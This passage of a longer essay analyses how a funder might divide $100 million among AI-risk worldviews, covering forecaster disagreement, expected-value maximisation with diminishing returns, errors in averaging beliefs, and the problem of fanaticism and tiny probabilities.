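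*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) developed the idea the following month as part of a case against merging worldviews' beliefs. Ngo observed that someone who never believes extreme claims will be right much more often than wrong. But extreme claims are the ones most likely to lead to extreme opportunities, so one or two mistakes could outweigh the benefit of all the correct dismissals. Overconfidence may hardly affect a worldview's advice, because it can leave the ranking of options unchanged. In the earlier discussion, Ngo had said that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of solving nanotechnology within a decade would probably recommend working on it, as would someone who thinks the chance is 90%.

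This seems right for advice about which problems deserve attention, but it is less convincing for the choice between a halt and research. MIRI prefers a halt partly because it is so confident that present methods will fail. If MIRI thought those methods had an even chance of working, more research might look better than a campaign that will probably not win a treaty. So a funder who thinks MIRI is overconfident has some reason to doubt its advice as well as its forecast.

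Advice is also harder to score than predictions, as Ngo admits. If a worldview offers advice about a dozen areas and you only enter one, you can't tell how good the rest of the advice was, but you could check a dozen predictions. Shah took three things a decision-maker could look at and gave each two rough scores out of ten, one for how easy it is to evaluate and one for how well it tracks how much good it would do to follow a person's recommendations.

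| What to look at | Ease of evaluation | Link to future impact |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 |
| What past advice would have achieved | 1 | 7 |

These are guesses, and Shah would combine all three informally. Ngo gave coherence a 5 for its link to impact, because he thinks the biggest successes often require strong, coherent views. Shah replied that most experts are already coherent, so coherence doesn't help much in choosing between them.

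Ngo also thought past advice was easier to judge than Shah did. He said the main effect of Yudkowsky's advice was that people started technical alignment work much earlier, which he and Shah both consider good. Shah agreed that the effect was probably positive but found even this case uncertain. Some machine-learning researchers dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky put them off, other people might have drawn attention to the problem without him, and his forceful rhetoric may have led people to work on the wrong problems. The hard-alignment view's current advice is even harder to judge, because nobody has yet tried an international halt on AI. In practice, a funder will have to rely mostly on what people believe and how accurate their predictions have been.

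### Whether the camps converge

If evidence and discussion were making informed people's estimates converge, the funder could use the value they were converging on. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in spring 2023 with an eight-week adversarial collaboration between 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, and all the concerned participants were experts in the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their numbers.

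Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups were closer about the very long run, giving median chances of 40% (concerned) and 30% (sceptics) that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A funder deciding how to spend money today needs to know about the coming decades, where the groups disagree most.

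Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, so the same evidence could move one group but not the other.

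For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. People who watch their peers so closely don't provide fully independent opinions, so double counting is a concern. The Forecasting Research Institute also found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism community, so some of them had probably already influenced one another.

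Forecasting records don't yet show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says those results should help show whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks.

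The newest estimates are still far apart. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimate of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts this with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The expert figures may already be out of date. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked in late spring about an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That attack resembles the demonstrations that the sceptics of 2023 said would change their views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the institute has started asking its expert panel some questions again, so later rounds could show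 whether the attack changed the sceptics' views.

The institute also launched a dashboard in September on which AI models forecast catastrophes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the models put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this skill transfers to other kinds of questions. The models were trained on what people write about AI risk, so a funder who counts them as a separate opinion may again be counting the same view twice.

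These numbers are chances of catastrophe, not credences in worldviews, but they put a ceiling on the credences. If the funder puts the overall risk at *p* and a worldview puts it at *r*, the funder's credence in that worldview can't be higher than *p*/*r*. Otherwise, the worldview alone would contribute more risk than the total. Here are the ceilings for the hard-alignment view, taking *r* to be 90%.

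| Whose estimate the funder adopts | Overall risk | Highest possible credence |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% by 2100 | 22% |
| Experts, 2026 | 2% by 2050 | 2.2% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.13% |

The middle row assumes that the catastrophe would come by 2050 if the hard-alignment view is right. Only someone who roughly agrees with the concerned group could use the 20% in the worked example. A funder who trusts the 2026 experts would have to cut it about tenfold. That would change the result under every rule except the favourite-theory rule, which picks the iterative view either way.

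Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) would reject putting weights on worldviews at all. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no validated method produces such numbers. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they say, you would ask for the evidence before acting on it. Their argument concerns government policy, where officials owe the public an explanation for burdensome restrictions. A private funder owes less of an explanation, but it still has to spend the $100 million, and any division of the money will favour some worldviews over others even if nobody writes the weights down. Their criticism is still a good reason for the funder to try weights across the whole range in the table before trusting any one answer.

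## Maximising expected value over a blended model

A funder who maximises expected value treats the three worldviews as hypotheses about the same world and splits the $100 million to do the most good on average, weighting each worldview by the funder's credence in it.

### How the formula splits the money

Let *p*ᵢ be the credence in worldview *i* and *v*ᵢ its stakes. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the budget that goes to the agenda this worldview favours, so that the shares add up to 1. The function *f* describes the returns to spending, meaning how the good done grows with the share spent. The funder chooses the shares that maximise

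Σ *p*ᵢ *v*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ),

where Σ means adding up over all the worldviews.

In the worked example, the good done is proportional to spending, so *f*(*x*) = *x*. Spending the whole budget on the halt campaign has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 units for research and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units for resilience. Each million dollars moved from research to the campaign adds 0.15 units. The campaign therefore gets all $100 million, even though the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that it will do no good.

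A tiny change in the inputs can reverse this all-or-nothing answer. If the funder lowers the credence in the hard-alignment view and divides the rest between the other two in the same 5 to 3 ratio, the campaign keeps the whole budget until the credence falls to about 5.9%. Below that, research gets everything. A funder whose credence fell from 6% to 5.8% would therefore move all $100 million from the campaign to research, yet nobody can estimate a credence in a worldview to within 0.2 percentage points.

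Real agendas have diminishing returns, because the best projects and people get funded first. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*x*^η, where *x* is the agenda's share of the budget and η (eta) sets how fast the value falls as *x* grows. Doubling an agenda's funding then halves the value of the next dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

At the best split, the last dollar must do the same expected good on every agenda. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from a worse use to a better one. The last dollar on agenda *i* does expected good in proportion to *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ^η. Setting this equal to one number, λ, for all the agendas and solving for the share gives

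*x*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ/λ)^(1/η).

Since λ is the same for every agenda, the shares are proportional to (*p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)^(1/η). With η = 1 they are proportional to 20, 5 and 0.3, so the campaign gets 20/25.3 = 79%. With η = 2 they are proportional to the square roots of those numbers, which are 4.47, 2.24 and 0.55. The last column below repeats the calculation with the hard-alignment stakes multiplied by 1,000. All figures are rounded.

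| Returns to spending | Halt campaign | Research | Resilience | Halt campaign, stakes × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| η = 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.02% | over 99.99% |
| η = 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 99.97% |
| η = 2 | 62% | 31% | 8% | 98.1% |

Diminishing returns make the allocation much less sensitive to small changes in credence. With η = 1, lowering a credence from 6% to 5.8% moves less than $1 million. But a worldview with enormous stakes still gets almost all the money. In the last column, research and resilience together get about $26,000 of the $100 million when η is 1, and about $1.9 million when η is 2. The worry about fanaticism arises because only the product of credence and stakes matters, so a credence of 0.02% with stakes of 100 million would produce almost the same split.

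As returns diminish more steeply, the shares approach an equal split of a third each, whatever the funder's credences are.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built curves of this shape into its Portfolio Builder, a 2024 tool for dividing donations between global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. Even with diminishing returns, maximising expected value usually puts most of the money into reducing existential risk, and often all of it. In one example, the user is optimistic about the other two causes and thinks existential-risk projects may well fail or backfire. The tool still recommends giving everything to existential-risk projects, because success would do so much good. Adding a little risk aversion to the same inputs moves all the money to the other two causes.

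### Money that is already there

In the formula, the value of a dollar rises without limit as an agenda's funding approaches zero. This is unrealistic, and it guarantees every worldview some money however little the funder believes it. When η is 1 or more, the total good done by the budget isn't finite, so *v* has to stand instead for the rate at which money does good once an agenda has the whole budget.

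Other donors have usually funded an agenda before the funder considers it, which removes the problem and changes the answer. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis points out that the impact of the next dollar depends on how much funding an intervention already has, which models of average cost-effectiveness leave out.

Suppose others already spend $10 million on halt campaigns, $150 million on empirical research and $40 million on resilience, and that η is 1. The expected good from the next dollar is then proportional to 20/10 = 2 for the campaigns, 5/150 = 0.03 for research and 0.3/40 = 0.008 for resilience. The campaigns would remain the best use of the next dollar until their total funding reached $600 million. So the funder should give them the whole $100 million, the same allocation as with proportional returns, even though returns diminish here.

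A split such as 79%, 20% and 1% is therefore better read as a target for everyone's money combined. Rethink Priorities suggests using its tool to work out an ideal allocation for the whole community, then giving to whatever is furthest below its ideal share. For a funder who is small compared with the field, this often means funding a single agenda.

### Doubt alone does not spread the money

Under this rule, uncertainty isn't by itself a reason for a donor to diversify, though people often say it is. Suppose the funder becomes much less certain, and instead of taking the hard-alignment stakes to be 100, thinks they are equally likely to be 0 or 200. The average is still 100, so every share in the table stays the same and the funder should spend the money the same way.

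A commenter in the forum thread *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal* distinguished two arguments for diversifying that Open Philanthropy had conflated in a 2016 post, and observed that they make opposite assumptions about whether the donor can compare the causes. In the first argument, cause A initially does more good per dollar than cause B, but its returns fall faster. A donor with enough money funds A until the next dollar would do more good in B, and then switches. This requires measuring both causes in the same units. In the second argument, the causes belong to worldviews that have no common units, so the donor gives something to each.

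When Rethink Priorities announced its *Cross-Cause Fund*, which spreads donations across causes, it appealed to diminishing returns, imperfect models and humility. Only the argument from diminishing returns is available to someone who maximises expected value. The fund's description starts with the question of where a marginal dollar is likely to do the most good. This section's rule uses the same question, and humility changes the answer only if it changes the estimates.

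The same thread discusses a conjecture from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He thought there was a theorem that if projects have logarithmic returns (η = 1) and most of the impact will come from whichever project turns out best, a donor should split the money roughly in proportion to the credence that each project is the best one. Another commenter doubted this, and the worked example supports that doubt. The funder has 20% credence in the hard-alignment view, but under logarithmic returns its agenda gets 79% of the budget. The conjecture does hold when all the worldviews have equal stakes.

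It also holds for a funder who maximises the expected logarithm of the good done. If worldview *i* is right, the good done is *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and its logarithm is log *v*ᵢ + log *x*ᵢ. The funder can't change the first term, so the stakes don't affect the best shares, which equal the credences of 20%, 50% and 30%. But this funder is averse to risk in the amount of good done. Diminishing returns are only a claim about what money can buy, whereas this risk aversion needs its own defence, since it means that helping the thousandth person counts for less than helping the first.

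### The order of averaging

A funder who blends the worldviews can easily do it in the wrong order. Suppose the funder gives equal credence to two worldviews and is considering an agenda that helps only if it works and developers adopt it. On the first worldview, the agenda has a 0.8 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of adoption. On the second, it has a 0.1 chance of working and a 0.8 chance of adoption, so each worldview implies a 0.08 chance of success.

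Now suppose the funder averages each estimate separately. The average chance of working and the average chance of adoption are both 0.45. Multiplying them gives about 0.20, two and a half times what either worldview implies. This product describes an agenda that is fairly likely both to work and to be adopted, which is not the case under either worldview. The correct order is to finish each worldview's calculation before averaging.

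| | Works | Adopted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second worldview | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08, not 0.20 |

Averaging each step separately can also make the result too low. If each step has a probability of 0.8 under one worldview and 0.1 under the other, the probability of both steps is 0.64 under the first and 0.01 under the second, which average 0.325. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives about 0.20. This pattern seems likely in alignment, since someone who expects a safety method to work may also expect companies to be sensible enough to use it.

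The reason is that averaging does not preserve independence. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, traces this result to papers by Robert Laddaga and by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. In the example, the two steps are independent under each worldview, so learning that the agenda works wouldn't change its chance of adoption under either one. But it would lower the funder's blended estimate of that chance from 0.45 to 0.18. Success would be strong evidence for the first worldview, under which adoption is unlikely, and would raise the funder's credence in it from 50% to 89%.

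Pettigrew also discusses Norman Dalkey's objection that updating each group member's credences on new evidence and then averaging them usually gives a different answer from averaging first and then updating, if the weights stay the same. In the example, if the funder updates each worldview on the agenda's success but keeps the weights at 50% each, the chance of adoption stays at 0.45. This is a good objection to a committee with fixed voting weights. It is less of a problem for the funder, whose weights are credences and should change when the evidence favours one worldview.

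Ngo illustrates the order-of-averaging error with a university application. On one worldview, you are very likely to get into MIT but would probably regret going. On another, you have almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. If you average the chance of admission and the value of attending separately, you appear to have a medium-good chance of a medium-good opportunity, which is more optimistic than either worldview.

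This can change a decision, as an invented example shows. On the first worldview, the chance of admission is 0.9 and the value of attending, compared with your next-best university, is −2. On the second, they are 0.05 and +10. If you would attend whenever admitted, applying is worth −1.8 on the first worldview and 0.5 on the second. The separate averages are 0.475 and 4, which multiply to 1.9. If the effort of applying is equivalent to losing 1 unit of value, applying is a net loss on both worldviews but a net gain on the badly blended model.

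The funder also loses a way to screen out unreliable advisers by collecting only final answers. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who asks two professors which state Richard Nixon lives in. The questioner suspects that professors are eccentric, so he also asks how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and will ignore any professor who doesn't answer zero. If he sees only their probabilities for New Jersey and California, he will include the eccentric professor's opinion in the average. Similarly, an adviser's estimate of what a halt campaign would achieve may look reasonable until the funder sees the assumptions behind it. The funder should examine each adviser's reasoning before setting the weights, then average the final results.

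### Ngo's objections to merging beliefs

Ngo accepts that a careful person could avoid the MIT mistake by combining only the worldviews' final expected values. But he thinks people rarely do this, and that when they defer to others they usually average credences claim by claim. He cites Garfinkel's use of deference to estimate the likelihood of AI risk. He also thinks combining final values has its own problems.

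One problem is that worldviews may differ on what to estimate. If cultural change is the best way to influence the future on one worldview and technical research is the best way on another, it may be very hard to put the two kinds of impact in the same units. This is less serious for the funder here, who can measure both a campaign and a research project by how much they lower the chance of extinction. The estimates would be poor, but they would be in the same units.

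Worldviews that differ in their values have no common unit for comparing them. One proposed fix is to rescale each worldview's values so that they have the same mean and variance across the options. Ngo objects that the result depends on how finely one divides the options. For example, a trip to Paris this weekend could count as one option or several, such as going today by plane and going tomorrow by train.

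The worked example has the same weakness. Suppose each worldview gives its own agenda a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. The three sets of values then have the same variance, so rescaling treats the worldviews alike. Now suppose the funder lists the iterative view's agenda as eight separate projects, making ten options in all. The hard-alignment and normal-technology views each give a 1 to one option in ten, for a standard deviation of 0.3. The iterative view gives a 1 to eight in ten, for a standard deviation of 0.4. Dividing by these standard deviations reduces the iterative view's influence relative to the other two by a quarter, even though only the way the funder wrote the list has changed.

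Ngo also worries about worldviews that contain good advice but make few accurate predictions. For instance, someone might have good reason to believe that following certain principles tends to turn out well, without being able to predict how. An expected-value calculation can't include this advice until someone turns it into a number.

A further objection is that a blended model should give your own worldview little weight, because many other people are at least as trustworthy as you are. If you count yourself and 19 equally reliable people equally, your worldview gets 5%, and you should almost never base an important decision on your own opinion. Greg Lewis, who has defended deferring in this way, accepts that conclusion, but Ngo thinks most people find it counterintuitive. He argues that developing and applying one worldview that you understand well works better in the long run.

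That seems right for a researcher, who may be the only person able to pursue a particular idea. But an expected-value calculation can include the benefit of having somebody test an unpopular idea, because that benefit is a result of the choice. The objection also has less force for a funder, who can pay other people to develop ideas the funder doesn't share.

Ngo's diagnosis is that merging beliefs happens too early, before each worldview has evaluated the possible strategies, and he would combine the strategies instead.

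### Opening up the worldviews

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, liked the problem Ngo had posed but thought his solution went in the wrong direction. In Wentworth's view, merging beliefs fails mainly because people treat each worldview as a black box that models the whole world. He thinks most worldviews are local, consisting of a few claims about what constrains the world that imply little about anything else. In most places, at most one of them gives a strong prediction, so you can combine them by using each where it applies. Real conflicts are rare, and resolving one means asking why each claim has held in the past and whether the reason still applies. Wentworth objected that Ngo's approach would treat worldviews even more like black boxes, because it would look only at the advice they produce.

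Ngo replied that this works for models from separate academic disciplines, such as economics and biology, but that he was concerned with broader worldviews. An environmentalist may know little about the economy and a neoliberal little about the environment, but each is confident that the details will support their general outlook. Similarly, Yudkowsky may make no strong prediction about any one part of the alignment problem but be confident that no combination of the parts adds up to a solution.

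Wentworth thought this was the kind of claim to extract, because it is simpler and more useful than a list of Yudkowsky's predictions or recommendations. Ngo pointed out that Christiano and most other alignment researchers believe a workable combination does exist. Anyone who builds a new worldview out of such claims will soon reach a contradiction. But if you first work out a policy from each worldview, the policies may be almost entirely compatible.

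Wentworth didn't think the contradiction had to be resolved straight away. Yudkowsky's claim might fit many situations, and so might a rival claim that a certain approach solves most problems most of the time, which Wentworth attributed to Shah for the sake of the example. The two claims conflict over alignment, so at least one of them must fail there. Until you can tell which, it is accurate to believe only that one of them fails. Forcing an answer without finding the mistake would make your beliefs less accurate. Ngo agreed, and said that forming a single all-things-considered credence was the kind of forced answer he opposed. He added that people still have to make decisions in the meantime. By the end, both suspected they mostly agreed.

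A blended model doesn't have to force an answer in the way they both disliked, if the funder evaluates each option under each worldview before averaging the results. Assigning 20% credence to the hard-alignment view and 50% to the iterative view keeps both as complete, incompatible descriptions of the world, so the funder never has to believe in a halfway world where present methods partly work. These credences express Wentworth's "one of them is wrong, but I don't know which", while also stating how likely each is to be wrong.

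His advice to look inside is still useful, because it can show that an agenda has effects under more than one worldview. The worked example assumed these away. To include them, write *v*ᵢₐ for the good that spending the whole budget on agenda *a* would do if worldview *i* is right. The expected value of that agenda, with proportional returns, is then

Σ *p*ᵢ *v*ᵢₐ,

which adds up its effects under all the worldviews.

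Suppose the funder concludes that the halt campaign would cause harm if the iterative view is right, perhaps because a badly enforced halt would let less careful developers take the lead. If the harm is 30 units, the campaign's expected value falls from 20 to 0.2 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 5, the same as research. If the harm is any greater, research gets the whole budget, even though the credences and the original stakes have not changed. The funder could learn more by asking what the campaign would do under the iterative view than by spending weeks deciding between a credence of 20% and one of 25% in the hard-alignment view.

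### Why it is the natural rule for disagreements about facts

A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has will consider how likely each disease is and how well each treatment works against it. Nobody thinks the doctor also needs a theory of compromise between diagnoses. If the worldviews disagree only about facts, the funder is in the same position, wanting one thing, such as a lower chance of extinction, but unsure which description of the world is true. By the ordinary rules of probability, the expected good of an option is then the credence-weighted sum that this rule uses, so a split with a lower sum has less expected good by the funder's own estimates.

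A separate argument supports averaging as the right way to combine beliefs. Pettigrew showed that if you combine several people's coherent credences in any way other than a weighted average, there is a single alternative set of credences that all of them expect to be more accurate than yours. The result assumes that accuracy is scored by a standard family of rules, under which people expect to score best when they report what they really believe.

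*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives alignment researchers similar advice about their own results. It recommends quantifying uncertainty about models and their structure with Bayesian or ensemble methods, and cites climate science, which combines many models, as a mature precedent. The comparison favours blending, but the inputs are much weaker in alignment. Climate modellers can check every model against the same temperature records, while the alignment worldviews differ most about systems that don't exist yet.

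The argument from ordinary decision theory gets weaker when people disagree about values as well as facts. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between options *x* and *y*, whose results depend on which of two states the world is in. Alice gives the first state a probability of 0.2 and Bob gives it 0.7. They also value the results differently.

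| | Probability of first state | *x* in first, second state | *y* in first, second state | Expected value of *x* | Expected value of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averaged inputs | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer *y*, but someone who averages their probabilities and their values separately will choose *x*. The correct order is to calculate each person's expected values first and then average them. This gives 4.25 for *x* and 5.95 for *y*, which again preserves their shared preference. However, no single set of beliefs and values then explains the choice, unless the chooser adopts Alice's or Bob's.

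Changing the method of averaging does not avoid this problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They proved that any such procedure can choose an option when everyone prefers another, unless one person's beliefs dictate the group's.

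The result matters less if some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who both want a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to favour the duel. The three therefore require the group to respect agreement only where everyone accepts the same probabilities. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of their values, which is a formal argument for blending. Metschl doubts that the duel settles Raiffa's case, because someone relying on a panel of experts has no independent opinion with which to overrule them. The funder is often in that position too. A further impossibility result applies to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to rank every option, and *Reservation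 of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces it to the same kind of accidental agreement.

None of these difficulties arises if the worldviews share their values. Suppose Bob adopts Alice's values but keeps his own probabilities. His expected values become 7.9 for *x* and 2.5 for *y*, and averaging them with Alice's gives 6.15 and 3.75. Using the average probability of 0.45 gives the same numbers. The blended model is then a set of beliefs that one person could coherently hold, and it can never reject an option that every worldview prefers. The rule therefore fits most of the disagreement between Soares, Hubinger and Narayanan better than it fits a dispute about whether future people count.

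The remaining objection is that people may be too bad at such calculations to base a whole budget on them. *The train to crazy town* (Chappell 2026) distinguishes ideal theory from imperfect practice, and recommends that fallible people divide resources among credible worldviews instead of maximising. A defender of expected value can answer that the calculation should correct for known weaknesses. If speculative estimates of stakes usually turn out ten times too high, the funder should divide the hard-alignment stakes by ten. In the worked example, that would cut the campaign's expected value from 20 to 2, and with proportional returns research would get the money. But the size of the correction is another estimate by the same funder whose estimates are in doubt.

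## Whether a small credence in enormous stakes should decide

In the worked example, the halt campaign gets the whole $100 million even though the funder thinks the hard-alignment view is probably wrong. Many people would accept that for a view with a 20% chance of being right, but far fewer would if the chance were one in a billion. Maximising expected value makes no exception for tiny credences.

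### How a view you disbelieve can take the budget

The objection has three premises. A reasonable person almost never has a credence of exactly zero in a worldview, because no evidence could then raise it. The stakes have no upper limit, since someone can always describe a worldview on which more lives depend on the decision. The rule depends only on credence multiplied by stakes. So a worldview with any credence above zero gets all or nearly all of the budget if its stakes are high enough.

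Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines a rule as fanatical if, for any probability of winning above zero and any sure thing of finite value, there is a larger finite prize that makes a gamble with that probability better than the sure thing.

The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2009 article. A mugger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will, handing it over has the higher expected value whenever the promised reward is worth more than a trillion wallets. If you tell him you are more sceptical, he can name a bigger reward.

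In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that involves no trickery, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but she reads that about 10¹⁹ are alive at any one time. She decides to spend nearly all her time and money on reducing insect suffering, though she remains almost sure that the project is worthless. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say insects outnumber humans by 11 to 12 orders of magnitude, but with 8 billion people the figure is closer to nine, or about 1.25 billion insects per person. The correction hardly changes her problem, because if her credence in insect sentience is one in a million, the expected number of sentient insects is still more than 1,000 times the number of people.

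Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't conclude that Heiyau is wrong, partly because high stakes sometimes should outweigh a low credence. Suppose you have 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and you only slightly prefer the taste of meat. It seems sensible to give meat up. It is difficult to find a rule that implies this without also implying that Heiyau should go and help the insects.

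### The trades that a cautious rule must refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every such rule has serious drawbacks. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

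There are three ways to respond. You can accept all the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. You can refuse one of them, which they call timidity. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

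Refusing a swap has awkward consequences, though it sounds like the easiest of these to accept. Suppose that, under a timid rule, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. You start with the 10% chance, and a raffle decides whether the rescue goes ahead. The rescue is then changed so that it saves 10,000 people, except that one time in 100 it malfunctions and saves 999. That is clearly better. Aenough similar second change makes it save 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. The timid rule therefore implies that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, although each multiplied the number saved in a successful rescue by ten and saved at most one fewer person in a rare malfunction.

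Wilkinson begins with a more ordinary choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, and funding speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people would buy the bednets, but Wilkinson thinks a rule that always favors the bednets has worse problems than fanaticism.

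One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose you think that no reward, however large, makes a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some reward could still make that chance better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the stakes of both options by 1,000 would change your answer, even though the odds are the same and every life still counts equally. If no reward could make it better than even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that an astronomical reward at the lower one is no better than a trivial reward at the higher one.

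Another argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose you judge an outcome by all the value in history, including whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, and you are very uncertain how much value that was. If the uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. On almost every theory of rational choice, the long shot is then better. Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore have to prefer the long shot today, while knowing that they would reverse that preference if archaeologists discovered exactly what had happened there, whatever the discovery was.

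Wilkinson doesn't put much weight on the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. Many respondents in one study thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are a fair reason to distrust intuitions about a 1% chance, but a weaker reason to distrust intuitions about a one-in-a-trillion chance, which it may not be a mistake to ignore.

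He also answers the complaint that long shots never pay off within one lifetime. Countless people make such decisions in moral matters, he argues, so some of the long shots will succeed. This reply works if the gambles are independent. It doesn't help much with the hard-alignment view, because that view is either right for everyone who funds a halt campaign or wrong for all of them.

Recklessness has serious problems too, and Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse it. A reckless person, who takes every good trade, will value any chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably still spend nearly everything they had searching for it, when they could have built an extremely good society.

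Timidity is hard to maintain if you have any doubts about it. Suppose you have 99% credence in a theory that caps the value of an outcome at 100, and 1% in a theory with no cap. On the second theory, an outcome can have any value *V*, so the average value, weighted by your credences, can be as high as 99 + 0.01*V*, which has no cap either. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows from two assumptions. The first is that your preferences and all the theories you find possible obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The second is that you prefer an option whenever it is better on at least one of the theories and worse on none. They accept that a reader might treat this as a reason not to use expected utility for uncertainty about values. Acting only on the theory you find most likely avoids the result.

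### What the remedies cost

If value has a ceiling, so that additional good counts for almost nothing beyond some point, no payoff can be large enough to make up for a tiny probability. But the ceiling also distorts choices with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to it. One coin toss then offers you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the ceiling, you should choose the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

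A ceiling can also favor new long shots. In another of their examples, everyone lives in a utopia, and historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the history books are right, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, can then be better than one that helps everyone alive if the history books are right.

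A ceiling wouldn't change the funder's choice between the campaign and research. Both are ways of preventing human extinction, so a ceiling that halves the value of preventing it halves the stakes of both views. The campaign's expected value falls from 20 to 10, and research's from 5 to 2.5.

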